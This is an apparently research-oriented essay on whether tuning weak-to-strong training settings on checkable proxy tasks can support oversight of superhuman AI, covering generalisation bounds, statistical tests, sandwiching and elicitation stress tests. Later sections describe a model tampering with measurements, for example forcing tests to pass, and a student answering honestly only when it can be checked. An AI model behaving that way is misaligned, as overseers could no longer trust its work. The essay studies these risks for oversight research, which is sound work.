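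Experimenters often tune settings that can take any value in a range, which makes *H* infinite and the union bound useless. *Provably tuning the ElasticNet across instances* (Balcan, Khodak and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for the elastic net, a form of linear regression with two penalties. It treats each dataset as one sample and chooses a single pair of penalties for all of them. For a given dataset, the plane of penalty pairs divides into finitely many regions, and within each region a simple formula gives the validation loss. This limits how many meaningfully different settings there are.

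The measure of that variety is the *pseudo-dimension*. It is the largest number of tasks on which the settings can produce every possible pattern of high and low scores, given a suitable cut-off for each task. For a model with *p* input variables, Balcan and colleagues show that the number of datasets needed for an error of ε grows no faster than

$$\frac{p^2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A linear probe on Llama 3 8B has 4,096 inputs. With an ε of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 1.7 billion tasks. Later work reduced *p*² to *p*, which still gives about 400,000 tasks. An experimenter with a few dozen tasks therefore gets a much better guarantee from a short grid written down in advance than from a continuous search.

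These figures are also worst cases. Balcan, Goyal and Sharma (2025), in *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks*, assume that the examples within each task are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution. With enough examples per task, their bound no longer grows with the number of inputs. But one term in the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, however many examples each task has. They also show that any fixed penalty value does arbitrarily badly on some task, so a guarantee can cover only the average across tasks.

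*Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) extends the theory to several hyperparameters and a wider class of models. It keeps the training objective separate from the one that scores the result, as weak-to-strong experiments do. *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reduces the number of tasks required and proves that, in several respects, it cannot be reduced further in the worst case.

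Neither paper gives a usable number for fine-tuned language models. Both assume that training finds the exact minimum of its objective, but a weak-to-strong student is usually trained for only a few passes through the data.

### Eight datasets, some of them related

Burns and colleagues tuned on eight datasets, which is too few to reliably tell two good values of α apart, but a small number of tasks can still be enough to establish a very large effect. Testing one frozen setting on the other 14 datasets requires no correction for the hyperparameter search. Even if the gain from the confidence loss varied across those 14 tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points of PGR, the 95% interval for the average gain would be about ±17 points, while the reported gain in the median was about 55 points.

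Related datasets provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Four of the 22 datasets come from the ETHICS collection, and at least four others (CosmosQA, DREAM, QuAIL and MultiRC) test reading comprehension. A setting that does unusually well on one dataset in such a group will probably do well on the rest.

Suppose the eight tuning datasets had included all four from ETHICS. If each pair of ETHICS results had correlation ρ and all other pairs were uncorrelated, the plain average over the eight would be as precise as an average over 64 / (8 + 12ρ) independent tasks. The experimenter could instead average the four ETHICS results first and count them as one task.

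| Correlation within ETHICS | Effective tasks, plain average | Effective tasks, ETHICS averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5 |

When the correlation is high, the plain average does worse because it gives half the weight to what is effectively one observation. Averaging within families first is a safer default if the experimenter doesn't know the correlation, and it keeps the collection with the most datasets from determining which setting wins.

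### Sixteen wins out of 21

EleutherAI's comparison of the confidence loss with plain training shows how much a conclusion can depend on the statistical test. The confidence loss won on 16 of 21 datasets, but neither the t-test (p = .135) nor the Wilcoxon test (p = .079) was significant at the usual 5% level. A third option, the sign test, looks only at the number of wins. If each dataset were equally likely to favour either loss, the chance of at least 16 wins would be

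$$\frac{1}{2^{21}}\sum_{k=16}^{21}\binom{21}{k} = \frac{27{,}896}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx .013$$

The three tests disagree because the confidence loss won often but lost by larger amounts. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, ignoring direction, and its p-value of .079 means that the ranks of the five differences where the confidence loss lost add up to about 75. Those five have an average rank of about 15, compared with about 10 for the wins. If they had been of typical size, the Wilcoxon p-value would have been about .02, close to the sign test's.

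The sign test supports the claim that the confidence loss helps on most datasets of this kind. An experimenter who selects settings by their mean needs to know whether the loss raises the average, and the t-test gives only weak evidence that it does. If the true effect were the size that the t-test result implies, about a quarter of a standard deviation, an experimenter would need around 100 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting it.

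Even the p-value of .013 is weaker evidence than it looks. EleutherAI tested three modified losses, and Campelo and Wanner recommend correcting for multiple comparisons with Holm's procedure. Under that procedure, the best of three results is significant at the 5% level if its p-value is at most .0167, which .013 satisfies. But EleutherAI also tried retraining a fresh student on the first student's labels. Counting that as a fourth attempt lowers the limit to .0125, which .013 narrowly exceeds. The 21 datasets also include SciQ twice, with and without its supporting text. If both versions were wins, counting them as one leaves 15 wins out of 20 and a p-value of .021.

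Campelo and Wanner recommend deciding before the experiment on the smallest difference worth detecting, and calculating the number of problems from that. An experimenter who also chooses the statistical test in advance can't pick the most favourable one later.

### Overfitting to the proxies

A hyperparameter search can overfit to the proxy tasks, just as a model can to its training examples. Suppose 20 settings are equally good overall, but each one's results vary independently between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The setting that scores best on eight proxy tasks will look about 3.3 points better than it is. Testing it on new questions from the same eight tasks won't reveal this, because it does perform better on those tasks.

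The problem grows when researchers revise a method after looking at its results. The formula for ε assumes that they fixed all *H* settings beforehand. If they choose new settings in response to earlier scores, *H* must include every setting they might have tried had the scores been different.

For example, suppose a team compares 20 settings, uses the winner to choose the next 20, and continues for five rounds. It runs 100 settings, but different winners could have led it to any of about 3.4 million. Keeping the error within 0.1 would take 415 tasks for 100 settings listed in advance and 936 for the adaptive search. Even 936 is enough only if each round's settings depend on nothing but which settings won earlier rounds. A team that studies the full table of scores has more ways to fit its choices to the proxy tasks.

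Rotating the held-out task removes this bias from the formal search but not from development, so the team also needs fresh tasks that it scores once, at the end. It should report the result on those tasks with an interval for the paired difference. To calculate the interval, the team subtracts the baseline's score from the frozen method's score on each task and uses the spread of those differences. The task has to be the unit here too, as the results of Lang and colleagues show. Averaged over their two supervisors, the confidence loss's advantage over plain training was 15 points of PGR on SciQ, 0 on BoolQ and 3 on CosmosQA. The mean is 6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±20. Treating the six combinations of dataset and supervisor as independent would shrink the interval to ±13, even though there are still only three tasks.

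### The assumption behind every number

All of these calculations assume that the proxy tasks and the target tasks come from the same population. Baxter's theorem requires that new tasks come from the same environment, and the guarantees for tuning across datasets require that the datasets come from the same distribution. Work on tuning optimisation algorithms makes the same assumption. *Tuning metaheuristics by sequential optimization of regression models* (2018) notes that the problems used for tuning are usually not the ones that matter in practice, so they have to be a representative sample of the ones that do.

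If the populations differ, more proxies can't close the gap. Suppose the average score of any setting differs by at most Δ between the two populations. The guarantee then becomes

$$\text{shortfall on the target population} \le 2\varepsilon + 2\Delta$$

Adding proxy tasks reduces ε but leaves Δ unchanged. If Δ is 5 points, a setting tuned on unlimited proxy tasks could still score 10 points below the best setting on the target tasks.

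When researchers draw tasks at random from a defined list, as Bellemare and colleagues did with Atari games, they can assume that the sample represents the rest of that list. The 22 NLP datasets are popular benchmarks that were not chosen this way. They exist because somebody could write down the correct answers, so whether they represent tasks that nobody can check is a separate question.

Balcan and colleagues also prove an online result that does not require the tasks to share a distribution. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the learner chooses penalties for each before seeing how well those penalties work. Under mild conditions on the data, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed pair of penalties, even if the kind of task keeps changing. But the learner has to see its true loss after every task, which requires ground truth for the target tasks themselves.

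## Does the protocol resemble supervising AI that surpasses humans?

The protocol gives an experimenter roughly the information a future supervisor will have. People who oversee a system more capable than themselves will still be able to check its work on many tasks, such as school mathematics, short programs, and forecasts whose outcomes are known by then, but not on others, such as judging whether a huge, intricate program is safe to run. They can tune a training method on the tasks they can check, but they will have to use it on the others without finding out how well it worked.

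Burns and colleagues suggest judging an experiment by whether its results rely on assumptions that will no longer hold when models surpass humans. Tuning α on the target task's true labels relies on one such assumption, because people supervising those models would lack these labels. Tuning on proxy tasks removes this assumption.

Other assumptions remain. Most objections to the analogy concern the ambitious claim that a held-out score predicts success on tasks nobody can check. A more modest claim is that the score is a fair estimate of how well the frozen method works on tasks like the proxies.

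### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a related design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model. They may question or train the model however they like, but they may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Experts judge the result at the end of each cycle and give no help before then. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same rule to software projects, where the expert evaluates the product but does not help make it.

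| | Tuning on proxy tasks | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Usually a small model | Non-expert people |
| Source of ground truth | Dataset labels | Experts |
| When ground truth may shape the method | During tuning on the proxies | Between cycles |
| What the supervisor does | Labels examples | Anything that needs no expert help |
| When training stops | When a frozen rule says so | When the non-experts are convinced |

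Sandwiching has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the technique, then start again. If they reuse the same task, the verdicts serve as validation labels and the task becomes a proxy. But Bowman and colleagues ultimately want a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across a wide range of tasks. A first attempt on a new task is a held-out test in the protocol's sense.

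Sandwiching is closer to the real problem than weak-to-strong experiments are, because its supervisors make human errors and must decide for themselves whether to trust the result. Weak-to-strong experiments don't require the supervisor to judge whether training worked.

The disadvantage is cost. In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by limiting participants to chatting with a fixed model and by using dataset labels instead of experts. Two groups of five people each answered 100 questions. One group answered exam questions, and the other had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. People using the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

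The researchers left out one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% against 57% on the exams, 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the model. The protocol would allow this, just as it allows an experimenter to drop saturated tasks, because the decision doesn't depend on how well the method under test works.

### Checkable tasks are easier than the targets

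The proxy tasks, which people can check, will tend to be easier than the target, and the best settings may change with difficulty. For example, keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helps mainly when the supervisor is often wrong. If the supervisor gets 80% of the proxy labels right, the experimenter will probably turn this filter off. The student would then train without the filter when it would help, on a harder target where the supervisor gets only 60% right. Harder targets may also involve unfamiliar data, and *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong weak labels can destabilise a student's training in that case.

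One reply is to tune on easy tasks and test on hard ones whose answers the experimenter knows. This directly measures how much performance is lost by tuning on easier tasks, at least up to the hardest task available. In the cases from Shi and colleagues, tuning filtering thresholds on grade-school maths and applying them to harder maths lost from 0 to 59 points of PGR, depending on the models and the number of filtering stages.

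A chess experiment by Burns and colleagues shows why the range of difficulty matters. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with Elo ratings below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on harder ones. A puzzle's rating rises with its difficulty for human players. The trained models generally beat the untrained ones on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than the untrained models and sometimes slightly worse. Testing only up to 1,500 would have suggested that the benefit continued.

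The results on the language tasks were more encouraging. With correct labels and the same number of examples, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, although including harder examples generally raised accuracy.

Both experiments test how training examples carry over to harder tasks, while the protocol carries over only hyperparameters and retrains the student on the hard task. The protocol may therefore cope better with a jump in difficulty. But the supervisor's labels also get worse as tasks get harder, and the experiments didn't test this because all their labels were correct.

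Another reply is to make the supervisor weaker instead of the task harder. The reading experiment did this with a five-minute limit, which left readers too little time to check their answers properly, although correct answers existed. An experimenter can build proxy tasks in the same way, from hurried human labels and answers that other people have checked slowly. However, a hurried reader may make different mistakes from someone who could not understand the story in any amount of time.

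### Human errors are easier to imitate

Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. The first is that a student may avoid a small model's errors but still copy a human's. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. It has had much less practice predicting a small language model's mistakes.

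This could make a large difference, since students recovered hardly any of the gap when the researchers put the supervisor's answer into every question. In a less extreme experiment, Burns and colleagues built a supervisor from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce it exactly, and then added random errors to its labels. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the errors.

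The remedy is to use human labels on the proxy tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results look similar when third graders supervise the strongest models. The protocol suits this well because a task's weak labels don't depend on the student's settings, so an experimenter could collect them once and reuse them for every learning rate, α and seed.

If human labels cost too much, the experimenter can simulate several kinds of error on each proxy and choose the setting with the best worst-case score. This guards against choosing a setting that happens to suit only one kind of error. It doesn't help when every setting fails, as in the experiment that included the supervisor's answer in the question.

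### Human answers are already in the training data

The other difference is that a strong model has often been trained on the answers. Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely that their models' training data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ. Weak labels then only have to elicit knowledge that people have already written down. Knowledge that no human has may be harder to elicit, because a model would have had to acquire it in some other way.

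In one test, AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised image models that had learned only from unlabelled pictures.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

So weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model did not learn from human answers, although the categories here were ordinary objects that people recognise easily.

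The two differences could require opposite changes to the settings. If the student copies errors more readily, it probably needs to stop training sooner or give the weak labels less weight. If its own knowledge is harder to bring out, it will be right less often when it disagrees with the supervisor, which favours a lower α and more weight on the weak labels. So a supervisor can't correct for both by adjusting the frozen value slightly in one direction.

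Human-labelled proxies don't fully solve this either. For questions whose answers people can check, the training data may contain both the common mistake and its correction, but for questions beyond human ability, it may contain only the mistake.

### Failures that fool the checker

All of these replies assume that the proxy labels are correct, which is false if a model can produce bad work that the checker accepts. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where an AI system makes results look good by interfering with the measurements. For example, a coding model might force the tests to pass instead of fixing the program.

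Each of their datasets has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. The trusted part contains no successful tampering, for two reasons. Labeling such an example correctly would require an extra measurement, and the researchers want methods that work even if tampering can corrupt that measurement too. It may also be impossible to construct examples sophisticated enough to fool the checker but simple enough for people to know what really happened.

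The same applies to proxy tasks. If they contain no deceptive failures, tuning can't select for settings that prevent them. If they contain some that nobody has noticed, tuning may favour settings that produce them. Suppose one setting produces a student that is right on 85% of a task and visibly wrong on the rest. Another produces a student that is right on 78%, wrong but convincing on 12%, and visibly wrong on 10%. The checker marks the convincing errors as correct and scores the students at 85% and 90%, so the experimenter picks the setting with the less accurate student. Scoring on a held-out task doesn't expose the mistake if the same checker supplies the labels there.

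One option is for researchers to build deception into the task. In one of the datasets, short programs move a diamond in and out of a vault, and some of them alter the sensors that detect whether it is there. Roger and colleagues wrote the 105 templates for these actions, so they know where the diamond is even when every sensor is wrong. Tasks like this could serve as proxies for supervising AI that surpasses humans, but they only cover tricks that people have thought of.

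Failed tampering could provide further examples. If a system hacks one of two cameras, the recordings conflict, so the checker can see that something is wrong. Roger and colleagues use such conflicts to train a detector and suggest that people could also deliberately produce partial tampering. Training on failed attempts helps only if successful tampering resembles them.

Roger and colleagues' results also suggest how well a detection method might transfer from one dataset to another. They tuned the training parameters for accuracy in predicting the measurements, which requires no ground truth, and used the true labels of the untrusted data only to decide which methods to feature in the paper. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. No method beat them on a dataset of programs that may pass their tests without being correct, so an experimenter who chose a method using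 only the diamond dataset would have gained nothing on the programs. Roger and colleagues can't tell whether the methods or the artificial datasets caused this failure.

A student could also behave differently when people can check its work. If it could recognise such tasks, it could answer honestly on them and deceptively elsewhere, and every proxy and held-out score would look good. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that pretrained models won't be deceptive in this way. The protocol makes the same assumption and cannot test it.

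### Stress tests of methods that need no labels for the task

Benchmarks may also be easier than real tasks in ways unrelated to deception. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting true answers from a language model on tasks people can't label. Some methods use no true labels (*unsupervised elicitation*), and others use labels only from an easier task (*easy-to-hard generalisation*).

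The methods either prompt the model with example answers, which may be its own earlier predictions, or train a linear probe to find a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. An unsupervised probe might be trained to give a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. The easy-to-hard probe is trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

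Simple methods of this kind look excellent on ordinary benchmarks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), a team with many of the same members, combined repeated prompting with a rule that the model's answers must not contradict each other. On standard datasets, this recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. They warn that the conditions were ideal, because the training sets were roughly balanced, no feature stood out more than the truth, and every question had an answer.

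Canavan and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time. The table reports some results as AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random item of the desired class above a random item of the other class. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Challenge | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | Pick the correct one of two maths solutions when the prompt says a professor agrees with one, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
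| Extra punctuation | The same, with extra marks in one solution | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Changed tense | The same, with one solution in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political leaning | Judge whether political statements are true | All but one type of method followed political leaning more closely than truth |
| Toxicity | Judge whether comments are sexually explicit | All but one method followed toxicity about as closely or more closely |
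| Imbalanced data | Detect malicious computer commands after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | AUROC of 0.75 at most, except for the easy-to-hard probe |
| Questions without answers | Score maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Some had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but all were too confident about the opinions |

The results in the first three rows are consistent with the idea that methods pick up whatever is most prominent to the model. A professor's view is probably more prominent than a change of tense. This matters for supervising very capable models because widely held human beliefs, including false ones, may also be prominent.

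Imbalanced training data had mixed effects. On maths, two unsupervised probes got worse when every training solution was correct but did as well or better when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers. On the computer commands, the unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this partly to features such as answer length.

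The balance of the commands did not affect the easy-to-hard probe, because it never trained on them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version, so a test on the small model alone would have been misleading.

To measure overconfidence, Canavan and colleagues compared how widely a method's scores spread on maths and on opinions. If *G* stands for the maths scores, *P* for the opinion scores and μ for their averages, then

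$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac12(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

A good method spreads the maths scores widely, because solutions are either right or wrong, and keeps the opinion scores close to the middle. Its relative confidence is close to 100%, while a method that treats the two alike gets 50%. Every method without true labels for the task scored below 60%. When the averages are equal, 60% means the maths scores spread only about 22% more widely than the opinion scores. One prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

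The researchers also tried combining several probes, and combining unsupervised training with labels from the easy task. These combinations sometimes helped, but no technique consistently did well.

### How the stress tests chose their own settings

Canavan and colleagues used part of the protocol themselves. To decide which layer of the model their probes would read from, they chose the one that worked best for one unsupervised probe on the unmodified maths dataset, then used it throughout. In effect, the maths dataset was the only proxy, and the layer was a frozen setting.

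Without reported results for the best layer on each of the other datasets, the transfer regret is unknown. Some of the probes' failures may come from a poorly chosen layer rather than from the method. Layer choice can't explain all the failures, because the prompting methods also had trouble and don't require choosing a layer.

The researchers did use the true labels to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe. Such a probe finds a direction that separates two groups of statements, but doesn't identify which group is true. They chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 was reversed to get 0.7, and none could end up below chance. Someone without labels might pick the wrong sign and get nearly everything backwards. The published scores are therefore somewhat too high, which makes the probes' failures more convincing. Under the protocol, the experimenter would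 have to choose the sign using labels from a different task, such as the number comparisons.

Shrivastava and colleagues were stricter about a similar choice. When they tried to reproduce an earlier unsupervised method on a dataset of chat replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They considered it unfair to report the peak, because someone using an unsupervised method can't assume they have a validation set good enough for deciding when to stop.

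Canavan and colleagues tested no weak-to-strong methods, but they note that those methods use similar confidence losses. The loss that Burns and colleagues introduced seems vulnerable to all three challenges. It reinforces the student's current predictions even if they match a professor's opinion instead of the truth. Its usual threshold assumes balanced classes. It also turns every prediction into a yes or a no, even for questions that have no answer. If none of the proxies has these features, tuning will not reveal the harm that a high α does when they are present.

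An experimenter can add such features to the proxies, and Canavan and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on datasets that contain them. They also warn that a method could pass all their tests and still fail on a real task for a reason nobody foresaw. Because the real task has no labels, the failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

### Can proxy tasks serve as a validation set?

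EleutherAI found that the benefits of different training methods varied across tasks, and noted that results also seem to vary with model size. It concluded that people supervising superhuman models would need a "validation set". Even if a model generalises well, someone has to verify this using a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

Experimenters normally use a validation set both to choose settings and to check whether the chosen model works. Proxy tasks can replace it for choosing settings when the best settings are similar across tasks. For checking the model, they can only show how often the method has worked on other tasks. EleutherAI's students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. If those datasets were independent random draws from some population of tasks, the failure rate in that population would be below about 13%, with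 95% confidence. But a supervisor can't use that figure to determine whether a particular student has failed on a particular task.

Proxy tasks are also least useful where EleutherAI sees the greatest need. When a method's results vary more from task to task, a supervisor has more need to check it on the target task, but success on the proxies is weaker evidence of how it will perform there.

Better tuning may not be enough. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers methods that combine data from a source task with weak labels for the target, using a setting λ to control the balance. Because both are biased, mixing them generally does not lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Suppose that on one kind of question the source points to an answer that is 2 too high and the weak labels to one that is 1 too low. Giving the source a third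 of the weight cancels the errors. If both are too high on another kind of question, no weighting removes the error, so tuning λ on proxy tasks cannot remove it either.

The arguments therefore support the modest claim, provided that the proxy and held-out labels are correct and the tasks represent the population in question. They don't establish the ambitious claim, which would require evidence that tasks nobody can check resemble the proxies in the ways that affect training, such as what mistakes the supervisor makes, what the student already knows, and whether bad answers look convincing. Harder tasks, human labels and planted deception can each make the proxies more like those tasks, but researchers can only test the resemblance on tasks with known answers.

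Failures on held-out tasks are easier to interpret than successes. If a frozen method follows a professor's mistaken opinion on grade-school maths, a supervisor has good reason not to rely on it for research questions where experts may be wrong. If it ignores the professor, the supervisor has ruled out only one known way for it to fail.
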